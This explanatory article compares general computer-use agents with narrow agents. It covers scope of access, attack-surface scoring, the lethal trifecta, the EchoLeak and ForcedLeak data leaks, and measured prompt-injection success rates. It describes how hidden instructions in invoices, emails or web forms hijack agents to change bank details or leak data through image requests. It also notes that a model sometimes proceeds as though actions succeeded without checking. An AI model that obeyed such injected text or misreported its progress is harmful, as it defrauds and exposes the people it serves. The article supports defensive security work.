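# General computer-use agents and narrow agents: access, security, reliability and assurance

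## General agents, narrow agents and scope of access

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading information, choosing an action and seeing the result until it has finished its task. The model itself only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, and whoever builds the harness decides which actions the agent can take. Some builders make a computer-use agent by giving the model a whole computer, which it operates by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. It can in principle use almost any program. Others build a narrow agent, which has only the functions and data it needs for one kind of task, such as processing invoices. The choice between these designs determines most of the agent's scope of access, meaning everything it can read, change or contact, including what its logged-in accounts allow.

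The definition of a computer-use agent is still changing. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defined these agents by their ability to see and operate graphical interfaces. Its revised version, *JARVIS or Ultron?* (2026), adds command-line tools and direct calls to other programs. The wider definition fits recent products, most of which combine methods, but it blurs the distinction between how an agent acts and what it has the power to do, which security depends on.

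### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide to screen control for the Claude models, includes a short program that runs the model in a loop. The developer's software sends the model a request, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop, and a list of available tools. The model responds with one or more tool calls, such as taking a screenshot or clicking at a certain point. The software runs them in order and sends the results, including any screenshots, back to the model. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call or after a maximum number of rounds, which is ten in the sample code.

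The model therefore has no direct connection to the computer. Every click passes through ordinary code that the developer controls, and that code can block it. However, the model can return a batch of several actions in a single reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and one batch may complete a whole multistep operation. So Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action in the batch.

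### A click and a function call

How much such a check can achieve depends on the form of the action. Anthropic's toolset for the desktop has 17 tools, and nearly all of them simulate mouse or keyboard input. The left_click tool takes a pair of pixel coordinates, measured from the top left corner of the screenshot. The type tool sends a string to whatever has the keyboard focus. The same click(x, y) call can therefore open a browser, delete a folder or confirm a bank transfer, depending on which window is in front.

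A typed tool such as send_email(to, subject, body) is a function with a fixed meaning and named arguments. Calling it sends an email regardless of what is on the screen, and a few lines of code can check the recipient against a list of permitted addresses before the email is sent. To apply the same rule to a click, the code would have to work out which button is at the click's coordinates, which message that button would send, and to whom.

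The screen may also change between the agent's inspection and its action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short delay can cause this kind of error, known as a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Inaccurate clicks have similar effects. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats click accuracy as fundamental, since a misplaced click leaves a form empty or a button unpressed. Later actions then go wrong too, because typing goes wherever the previous click put the focus. Anthropic therefore instructs developers to abandon the rest of a batch of actions at the first failure, and it acknowledges that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking.

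A tool call with a fixed meaning can still have a bad outcome. For example, an agent that can email only permitted recipients can still send one of them the contents of a confidential file, because the body of an email is free text. Some functions also have typed parameters that do little to limit what an agent can do. The tool run_command(text) passes its argument to the operating system, so the argument can contain an entire program.

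### Five meanings of "narrow"

People who call an agent narrow may have any of five properties in mind.

- Interface: the form in which the agent acts, from raw clicks to a few typed tools.
- Permissions: what those actions may change, such as files, records, settings or money.
- Readable data: what can enter the model's input, whether or not the agent can alter it.
- Network reach: which outside machines, websites and people the agent can contact.
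- Task: the job for which the operator has built or instructed it.

The breadth of an agent's interface, what it can read, what it can change and which outside systems or people it can contact vary independently. A coding agent works entirely in text, a narrower interface than a desktop, but it usually has a shell, the program through which a user types commands to the operating system. Depending on the account's permissions, a shell can delete files, install software and send data to other machines. A computer-use agent on an empty virtual desktop, with no accounts and no internet connection, has a very broad interface but access to almost nothing. A research assistant may be able to read the open web and every document in a company without being able to change anything. An agent that updates a database on an isolated network can ruin the records even though it cannot contact anyone outside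 it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish between how abstract an action is and how much authority it carries. They describe a click as a low-level action that means little in itself but can be highly dangerous if it confirms a destructive operation. A shell command is easier to audit because its text records what the agent tried to do, but it usually has more direct power over files and networks. Replacing the screen with a text interface may therefore improve the record of an agent's behaviour while increasing the damage a single mistake can do.

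Narrowness of task is the property that is easiest to misread. An operator can tell a desktop agent to pay invoices and do nothing else, but that instruction doesn't remove any of the agent's permissions. Narrowness is a security property only to the extent that software outside the model enforces it.

### Products in 2026

Desktop agents that run on the user's own machine are among those with the broadest access. Anthropic introduced one for Macs in March 2026 and extended it to Windows in early April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). The agent works in the user's own applications and has access to any accounts that are open there.

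An isolated desktop gives the agent the same interface in a separate environment. Anthropic's reference version runs in a container, a walled-off environment on a host computer, with a virtual display, the Firefox browser, the LibreOffice office programs and a file manager. It contains only the files and accounts the developer puts there. If the developer adds a password for a live service, the agent can access that service too, and Anthropic warns that working in applications that require a login raises the risk of harm from hostile content.

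Browser agents can use a web browser but not the rest of the desktop. Anthropic offers developers a separate browser tool whose functions read and act on the web page. For ordinary users, its assistant Claude Cowork can work either in a browser built into the Claude application or, through an extension, in the user's own copy of Chrome. The two look alike on screen, but the user's own Chrome is often already signed in to mail, shopping and work systems. For many office workers, those accounts are most of what an agent could reach with access to the whole computer.

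Coding agents such as Claude Code run in a terminal, a text window for typed commands, where they edit code, run tests and submit changes. Even here the category is unstable: *Claude Code Can Now Run Your Desktop*, an article on DevOps.com, describes the extension of the tool beyond the terminal to any application on a Mac. (Coding agents can also exceed their apparent scope without any such upgrade.)

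Assistants with connectors reach other services, such as Gmail, Google Drive, Microsoft 365 or Slack, through ready-made links. Cowork belongs here and also further up the range, because according to Anthropic it tries connectors first, which the company calls the fastest and most reliable path, then a browser, then the screen. This order should reduce misplaced clicks in daily use, but it does little to limit what could go wrong, because an attacker who gains influence over the agent has no reason to follow it and will look for the route with the widest access.

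Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* describes a commercial narrow agent inside Business Central, the company's business management software, that processes vendor invoices emailed as PDFs. It watches one mailbox, which Microsoft recommends reserving for the purpose, and handles only emails with PDF attachments. Microsoft lists limits of 100 emails a day and, for each attachment, 5 megabytes and ten pages. The agent acts as a Business Central user with access only to the parts of the product it needs, and Microsoft advises customers to review its drafts before approving them. Even a product for a single workflow can have more power than its core job requires. This agent can also help create new vendors, a step that someone sending a fraudulent invoice could use to be added as a payee.

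The Payables Agent also illustrates the difference between a narrow agent and a narrow model. Its makers train a narrow model for a single job, such as locating the total on a scanned bill, so it has no other skills to misuse. The Payables Agent runs on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting service for OpenAI's models, according to the software vendor Invoice Data Extraction's summary of Microsoft's documentation. An agent built this way can contain a model that is able to write programs or persuasive letters. The agent is narrow because it has no tool for running the programs or sending the letters. Restricting its tools does not make the model harder to deceive.

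### Basic security terms

In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for this kind of deception. It built on examples by Riley Goodside, who had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an order to ignore the directions and output a taunt, and the model output the taunt. The attack worked because developers joined their own instructions and the outside text into one string. Willison compared this with SQL injection, in which a malicious entry in a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on existing designs.

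In a prompt injection, an attacker places text or images in material an agent will read, such as a web page, file or invoice, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Anthropic trains its models to resist these attacks and runs classifiers over screenshots to flag suspicious content, but it still tells developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions.

An injected instruction does the most harm when an agent has ambient authority, meaning power that comes with where it runs, whether or not the task needs it. In computer security, the term has a more exact sense. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses it for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares this to doors without keys that open automatically for anyone allowed through. A bank's website works this way once a clerk has signed in, because it accepts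 the next payment order without checking which task the order is for. A program manipulated into misusing its authority is called a "confused deputy". The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* applies the idea to AI agents and recommends that each grant of authority state which action it allows on which resource.

Least privilege is the opposite policy. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also gave a reason relevant to assurance, which is that fewer programs hold each privilege, so fewer need to be audited when a question arises about its misuse.

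The limits on an agent's access can be enforced by a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy and that nothing can bypass. The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which required the mechanism to resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The report faulted GCOS III, an operating system of the time, partly because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to examine exhaustively. A large language model fails the size requirement by a far greater margin, so the monitor has to sit outside it. A small monitor can enforce a rule about email recipients, but a rule about clicks needs a component that can interpret a screen, and that component may be nearly as hard to analyse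 as the agent.

### An office that pays invoices

Consider an office whose suppliers send invoices by email. A clerk opens each one, finds the matching purchase order in the accounts software, and pays through the bank's website. The office wants an agent to do this work and can choose between two designs.

Design A is a desktop agent with open sessions in the email program, the accounts software and the bank. It does the clerk's work in the same windows. If an invoice lacks an order number, the agent can search old correspondence for it, and if a supplier moves its invoices to a web portal, the agent can collect them there. Nobody has to write new software for these cases. The same sessions would also let it email a stranger, change a supplier's account number or pay someone the office has never dealt with.

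Design B has three functions: one reads an invoice and returns its contents, one matches the invoice to an order, and one queues a payment. Before a payment is queued, ordinary code checks that the supplier is already on the office's list and that the amount is below a set limit. The account number comes from the list, so the agent cannot supply one. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that the default is no access and the designer must justify each permission.

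| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Three typed tools |
| Permissions | Whatever the clerk's accounts allow | Queue payments to known suppliers below a limit |
| Readable data | The mailbox, the accounts, bank statements and local files | Invoices and purchase orders |
| Network reach | Any site or address open to the desktop | The office's own systems, through the three functions |
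| Task | Whatever the current instruction asks for | Matching and paying invoices |

Suppose an invoice contains an instruction in tiny print to replace the supplier's bank details and pay at once. Design A permits every step, so the outcome depends on whether the model detects the malicious instruction. Design B has no function for changing bank details, so the model cannot comply even if it fails to detect the instruction. It could still queue an inflated payment to a genuine supplier, as long as the amount is below the limit. Design B also stops when a new supplier sends its first invoice or an existing one sends a credit note, and a person has to take over.

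## How wider access enlarges the attack surface

An instruction hidden in an invoice can do more harm through Design A's desktop agent than through Design B, because the desktop agent has more power for an attacker to misuse. Security engineers would say the desktop agent has a larger "attack surface", which loosely means all the ways an attacker can get into a system and cause damage. The term also has an exact definition and a method for comparing two systems, although many people use it only as a metaphor.

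### Measuring an attack surface

The definition comes from Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, who developed it for ordinary servers. They started from the observation that many attacks either send data into a system or take data out of it. An attacker can do this through three kinds of resources:

- Methods: functions in the program that receive data from outside (entry points) or send data out (exit points).
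- Channels: the connections through which an outsider reaches the program, such as a network socket.
- Untrusted data items: files, cookies, database records and other stored data that both the program and the attacker can use.

Some of these resources are much more useful to an attacker than others. A function that runs with an administrator's rights can do more damage than one with an ordinary user's rights, and a function open to anyone is easier to exploit than one behind a login. The researchers therefore divide each resource's damage potential by the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it. They add up the results separately for each kind of resource, which gives three numbers:

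attack surface = ( Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) )

Here d is damage potential, e is effort, and the sums run over all the methods m, channels c and data items i that an attacker can use.

Their comparison of two open-source mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, shows how the arithmetic works. Courier opened two network connections that anyone could reach, each worth 1 ÷ 1, and a local one that required a login, worth 1 ÷ 4, so its channels totaled 2.25. Cyrus opened one more public connection, which brought its total to 3.25. Courier had the larger total for data items, at 72.13 compared with 66.50 for Cyrus. Neither server was better on every count, so an administrator would have to decide which kind of exposure mattered more.

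The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change the ranking. When the researchers compared the methods of two file-transfer servers, Wu-FTPD had the larger attack surface under one set of weights (444.6 to ProFTPD's 349.7), but ProFTPD had the larger one under another (1785.3 to 1672.1). If one system exposes everything the other does and more, however, it has the larger surface whatever weights the assessor picks.

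A large attack surface means that an attacker is likely to need less effort to exploit a system's flaws and can do more damage with them. It does not mean that the system has many flaws. Both office designs share the most important flaw, which is that hidden text can deceive the model. The measure covers only attacks that send data in or take data out, so it excludes mistakes an agent makes on its own.

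### The two office designs compared

When adapting the measure to agents, it makes more sense to count the operations an agent can carry out than its tools, since a single click tool can press any button in any program. The weights in this table are illustrative, not measured. Damage runs from 1 to 5. An effort of 1 means anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can use the resource, and an effort of 4 means the attacker must already be a listed supplier or have a foothold inside the office.

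| Resource | Design A: damage ÷ effort | Design B: damage ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Match it to an order | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Read other mail and files | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | None |
| Send email to anyone | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | None |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 5 ÷ 1 = 5 | None |
| Make or queue a payment | 5 ÷ 1 = 5 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| **Methods, total** | **19** | **2.5** |
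| Incoming invoices | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Web pages | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | None |
| Other programs on the desktop | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | None |
| **Channels, total** | **2.25** | **1** |
| Stored invoices | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Other stored mail and downloads | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | None |
| Purchase orders and supplier list | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| **Data items, total** | **2.25** | **1.25** |

Design A can do everything that Design B can, with fewer restrictions, so it would have the larger attack surface under any reasonable weights. The size of the gap depends on the weights chosen, so scores of 19 and 2.5 do not mean that the desktop agent is about eight times as dangerous.

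The payment row shows how much one argument of one function can affect the score. Design B scores only 0.5 there because the model cannot choose the account number or exceed the limit. If it could do both, the row's score would rise to 5 and the total for methods to 7, even though the agent would still have three tools.

Design A's extra channels are easy to underestimate. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, point out that an attacker can reach the model through the screen. A tooltip or banner can carry an instruction to the model as an image, which a filter that inspects only text will miss. They also list linked files, page layout and the output of other tools, such as error messages, as inputs an attacker may control.

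Attacks can also come through other software running alongside the agent. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that the agent started a built-in task when it registered a click, without checking that the click came from a person. This is the confused deputy problem again, since the other extension can use the agent's access to the mail.

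### How much of a computer a task uses

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a system for copying live workspaces, measured how much of this access an agent needs. It used tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 jobs in browsers, office programs and other desktop software, and recorded the files and system calls involved when a research agent called Agent S3 and a person each did the same task. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. An unrestricted machine offered more than 400 system calls and more than 100,000 files. Across a variety of tasks, both the agent and the person used roughly a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

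This is good evidence that a desktop agent has far more access than any one job requires. It is much weaker evidence of how much risk would be removed by cutting the excess, because files and system calls differ so much in their value to an attacker. Most of the 100,000 files on a computer are of little interest to a thief. A browser's stored login sessions take up very few files, and a browser agent paying invoices needs those files. The agent also needs the system calls that open files and network connections, which are enough to copy a confidential document to another machine.

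Much of what an office agent can do doesn't show up in its file access and system calls. Paying a supplier and paying a criminal can involve the same files and calls, because the bank's server carries out the payment. This is the problem of ambient authority. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

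A general agent also needs more access than any single task uses, because an operator who doesn't know tomorrow's task has to allow for every likely one. Huang and colleagues found that, even for known tasks, recordings of people didn't show all the access an agent needs, because agents also run scripts and automation tools that people do not use directly. Jobs such as installing software or changing system settings needed irregular and sometimes privileged access, and the researchers set them aside for separate policies.

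### Three powers that together allow theft

The attack-surface measure scores each resource separately and adds up the scores. In the table, the ability to email anyone adds 4 to Design A's score whether or not the agent can read anything worth stealing. But an attacker can steal data only with all three of a way to instruct the agent, data worth taking, and a way to send it out.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) proposes a simple test, which is whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's message, collect private data as the message directs, and send the data to the attacker.

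The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these powers. If an agent reads private files and hostile web pages but cannot send anything out, an injected instruction may spoil its answer but cannot leak the files. The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to the risk of theft. An agent with thirty tools for searching public records has no private data to leak. By contrast, Willison describes a single tool that combined all three powers, a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and submit changes in a way that exposed the private code.

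The ability to communicate externally is the hardest to recognise. Any request to a web address can carry data in the address itself, including the request a browser makes to load a picture. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes a case from May 2026 in which the only emails Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send without approval were to the user's own inbox. But those emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, and when the user opened one, the attempt to load an image could pass data to an attacker.

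Restricting an agent's ability to send data out is often the most practical defence. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests. Injected instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but an attacker has fewer ways to extract data. Willison approved of the design because its restrictions do not rely on another model's judgement. He also thinks that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three powers to restrict without making an agent much less useful.

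Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test beyond theft. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" covers actions such as deleting a record or paying a bill, so the rule applies to fraud and sabotage as well as leaks. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

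Willison initially welcomed the rule, but in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers* (2025) he objected that one of the pairs it permits is unsafe, because an agent that reads untrusted material and can change things may do harm without any access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a company's website has no secrets to leak, but a malicious comment could make it publish a false announcement. Willison admitted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, and says that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

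The rule is also hard to apply to the invoice office. Design A clearly has all three properties. On a strict reading, so does Design B, which reads invoices from outsiders, sees private purchase orders and queues payments. Meta's examples suggest a looser reading, in which an email agent lacks the third property if it can write only to trusted recipients. On that reading, Design B also lacks the third property, because it can pay only known suppliers. However, whether the remaining risk of inflated payments is tolerable depends on the size of the payment limit, which is not captured by counting properties.

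### An email assistant and an empty desktop

Some agents are narrow in every obvious sense and still have the whole trifecta. Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that summarises new messages, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. It could work with three typed tools, the same number as Design B. But anyone can email it, the mailbox is full of private correspondence, and it can send that correspondence to anyone.

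Whoever controls an email assistant may also be able to take over the user's other accounts, because many websites let users reset a forgotten password by email. Willison gives the example of a message that tells the assistant to forward password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete them.

Meta suggests three ways to make Email-Bot safer, and each makes it less useful. It can read mail only from trusted senders, in which case it ignores new customers. The developer can remove its access to sensitive data, for instance by running it in a test environment, but then it is no longer managing anyone's real inbox. Or it can write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft, which means that someone has to read the drafts. (The option of trusting certain senders has a further weakness, because an attacker may have broken into a trusted sender's account.)

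The other extreme is a desktop agent on an empty virtual machine, with no saved logins or personal files. A hostile web page may hijack it as easily as Design A, but the attacker would gain very little. Meta similarly recommends that a research assistant that browses the open web use a restricted browser with no saved session data.

The agent could still reveal any confidential details in the user's request. An attacker could also use the machine's internet connection to send spam or fill in forms on other sites. Or the attacker could make the agent return a false report that the user then relies on. If the operator also removes the internet connection, little risk remains except that of a false report.

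The email assistant with three functions therefore poses a much greater risk of private data theft than the empty desktop with every program installed. But the desktop is safe only while it stays empty. To pay invoices with it, the office must log in to the bank, which turns it into Design A.

### Leaks from business assistants

Security researchers have found the trifecta in commercial products that cannot operate a desktop. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. The official vulnerability record rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

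Copilot answered employees' questions by searching their organisation's email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack in which an outsider only had to send an employee an email containing disguised instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with genuine documents. Following the instructions, the model would put the most sensitive information available in an image address. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it would send the information out without anyone clicking. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

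Copilot could take few kinds of action, but it could read a very wide range of data. The attack did not require a tool for sending email, because data could leave through the software that displayed Copilot's answer. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links and its list of sites from which the browser could load images. The classifier missed the email because the wording seemed to address a human reader.

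ForcedLeak, a vulnerability found by Noma Security in July 2025, affected Agentforce, a platform for building agents on the customer database of the software company Salesforce. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it had a severity score of 9.4 and affected organisations using Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves enquiries from a public web form as sales leads. An attacker could put instructions in the form. Willison (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak* that when an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent could follow the instructions and send out details of other leads through an image request.

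Salesforce allowed its interface to load images only from a list of approved sites, but one address on the list had expired. The researchers registered it and received the data. Salesforce has since secured the address again. Salesforce Ben reports that the company began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for the agent's output on 8 September 2025. The saved form is what Manadhata and colleagues call an untrusted data item, because an outsider writes it and the agent reads it later. An office that examined only its agent's live connections would miss the form.

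### Whether less access means less risk

The security case for narrow agents is that an attacker may hijack any agent that reads outside material, but a hijacked agent can do only what its access allows. A narrow agent has less access than a general one, so it can do less damage and is less risky. Each step of this argument is plausible but has exceptions.

Hijacking is a well-established risk, but its likelihood varies with the model and its safeguards, and some recent tests recorded no successful attacks. If models became impossible to hijack, limiting their access would still reduce the damage from mistakes, but the security argument for those limits would be much weaker.

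It is almost true by definition that a hijacked agent can do only what its access allows, if "access" includes everything the agent can cause. In practice, an office works from a list of tools and permissions that may be incomplete. For example, a list of Copilot's tools would not have shown that displaying an answer could send data out of the company. Even the strict limits in Design B hold only if the code that enforces them is correct.

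An agent with a narrower task does not always have less access, as the email assistant and the empty desktop show. Design B has less access than Design A because its powers are a subset of the clerk's. A purpose-built agent may have powers that its users lack. Suppose that the office's clerks may pay suppliers but not add them. An agent that could create suppliers, as Microsoft's Payables Agent can help to do, would open a route to fraud that a desktop agent using the clerk's account would not.

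The last step, from less damage to less risk, is the weakest, because risk also depends on how often something goes wrong. Suppose a clerk watches Design A's screen, so attackers succeed with only one in 1,000 malicious invoices, and each success costs £50,000. The expected loss is £50 per malicious invoice. Design B runs unattended and attackers succeed with one in 100, but a £1,000 payment limit keeps the expected loss to £10. If the office raises the limit to £10,000 so that fewer invoices need a person's attention, the expected loss rises to £100, twice that of Design A. People may supervise a narrow agent less because it seems safe, and they may loosen its limits for convenience.

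Restricting an agent can also move risk to the staff who take over its work. When Design B cannot process an invoice, it stops and a clerk with full access to the email, the accounts and the bank takes over. A fraudster who knows this can send an invoice that the agent will reject, and then try to deceive the clerk.

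## Measured hijacking rates for screen, browser and coding agents

The expected losses for the two office designs were based on invented hijacking rates. Developers and security firms have measured real rates, which help show whether the same model is easier to hijack when it works through a screen than through text. If it is, attackers not only gain more from hijacking a desktop agent but also succeed more often. Tests from February 2026 clearly suggested that models were easier to hijack through a screen, but tests from September found the opposite for two newer models.

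Testers report attack success rates in two ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Each test scenario combines a task with something the attacker wants the agent to do, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes 200 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each, the attempt-level rate is 0.5% and the scenario-level rate is 100%. The attempt-level rate matters more to an office worried about a fraudster who sends one email to thousands of companies, while the scenario-level rate matters more if the fraudster is likely to keep trying the same office.

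### The gap in February 2026

Anthropic publishes a system card of test results with each major model, and VentureBeat reported the card's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

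The figures for one attempt and 200 attempts look inconsistent at first. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance that all 200 would fail would be 0.822^200, or about 1 in 10^17, so the attacker should have succeeded practically every time. A 78.6% success rate over 200 independent attempts corresponds to a chance of only 0.77% per attempt.

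The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's later screen test has 14 scenarios, and 78.6% and 57.1% correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14. If the February test also had 14, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios, and about 23% of single attempts succeeded on average in the other eleven. An office can't estimate its own risk from such an average, because it doesn't know whether paying invoices resembles the eleven vulnerable scenarios or the other three. With only 14 scenarios, a 95% confidence interval for the 78.6% figure would run from about 49% to 95%, even if the scenarios were a random selection of office tasks.

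An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, showed a similar pattern in results The Decoder reported from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models. A single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% in 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than the single-attempt rate suggests, because attacks keep failing in some scenarios.

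### The opposite result in September

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as coding, screen and browser agents. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. For coding and screen control, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade improves its injections through search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade for coding, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

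The table gives the hijacking rate per attempt, then the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt. All results are for models with thinking enabled and without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Test | Scenarios × attempts | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 40 × 200 | 9.26%; 31 | 2.68%; 27 | 0.30%; 7 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 40 × 200 | 56.87%; 38 | 90.93%; 40 | 19.47%; 36 |
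| Screen control, Shade | 14 × 200 | 0.07%; 2 | 0.18%; 1 | 2.25%; 4 |
| Browser, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 110 × 10 | 2.64%; 10 | 2.09%; 7 | 0.28%; 2 |

The stronger Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 about 500 times as often in coding as Shade did through the screen. This is the opposite of the February result and undermines any simple rule that a wider interface makes a model easier to hijack.

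Anthropic also ran the tests with its prompt injection probes, which inspect the results of tool calls and flag likely injections before the model acts on them. Against the stronger Shade attacker, the probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80% for Fable 5.1 and from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5. However, the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 for Fable 5.1, and it stayed at 40 out of 40 for Opus 5.

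For the browser test, Anthropic used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. The unprotected figure of 2.64% is useful for judging the model, but Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic tested, always runs the probes, so its customers never use the unprotected configuration.

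### Why these tests cannot rank the interfaces

The attackers differed in skill and preparation. Gray Swan trained the original coding attacker on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. The screen-control attacker optimised its injections directly against the 14 test cases. Professional testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then reused these attacks on newer models, with ten attempts per scenario instead of 200. A low browser rate could therefore mean that browsers are safer, that the attacks were out of date, or that ten attempts were too few.

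Whether Sonnet 5 appears easier to hijack in coding or on a desktop depends on which version of the Shade attacker is used in the coding tests. Its attempt-level hijacking rate through the screen was 2.25%. That is more than seven times its coding rate against the original Shade attacker, but less than an eighth of its coding rate against the stronger version. Both coding tests used the same 40 scenarios.

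The small number of screen scenarios adds to the uncertainty. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only 0.07% of attempts, but the two successes were in different scenarios, so at least one attack succeeded in 14% of scenarios. All five successful attacks on Opus 5 were in one scenario. Opus 5 therefore had the lower scenario-level rate, although Fable 5.1 had the lower attempt-level rate. Anthropic considers the difference in attempt-level rates indistinguishable from noise.

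Model settings can matter as much as the interface. Turning thinking off raised Opus 5's attempt-level hijacking rate through the screen from 0.18% to 3.57%. Against the stronger coding attacker, it lowered Opus 5's rate from 90.93% to 84.94% but roughly doubled Sonnet 5's, to 40.30%. Gray Swan also found that some runs for earlier system cards had used thinking despite being labeled as not using it, which is another reason for caution when comparing figures across documents.

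In one test in the same system card, the screen was still the weakest surface. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios that cover coding, screen control and tool use. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The tool-use scenarios are the closest of the three to Design B, so this result mildly supports the idea that typed tools make a model harder to hijack.

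The support is only mild because Gray Swan recorded five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs. A few more successes in coding would have changed the order. A better experiment, which none of these tests ran, would give one model the same tasks through a screen and through typed tools, with the same malicious goals, and let an attacker put equal effort into each.

### Attacks that succeeded through an older model

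Fable 5.1's high hijacking rate on coding tasks is poor evidence about Fable 5.1, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered most of the requests. Anthropic runs a classifier to detect signs of hacking, and when it is triggered, the product can send the request to Opus 4.8 instead. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, is meant to stop people misusing the newest model, but injected text in a coding task can also look like hacking and trigger it.

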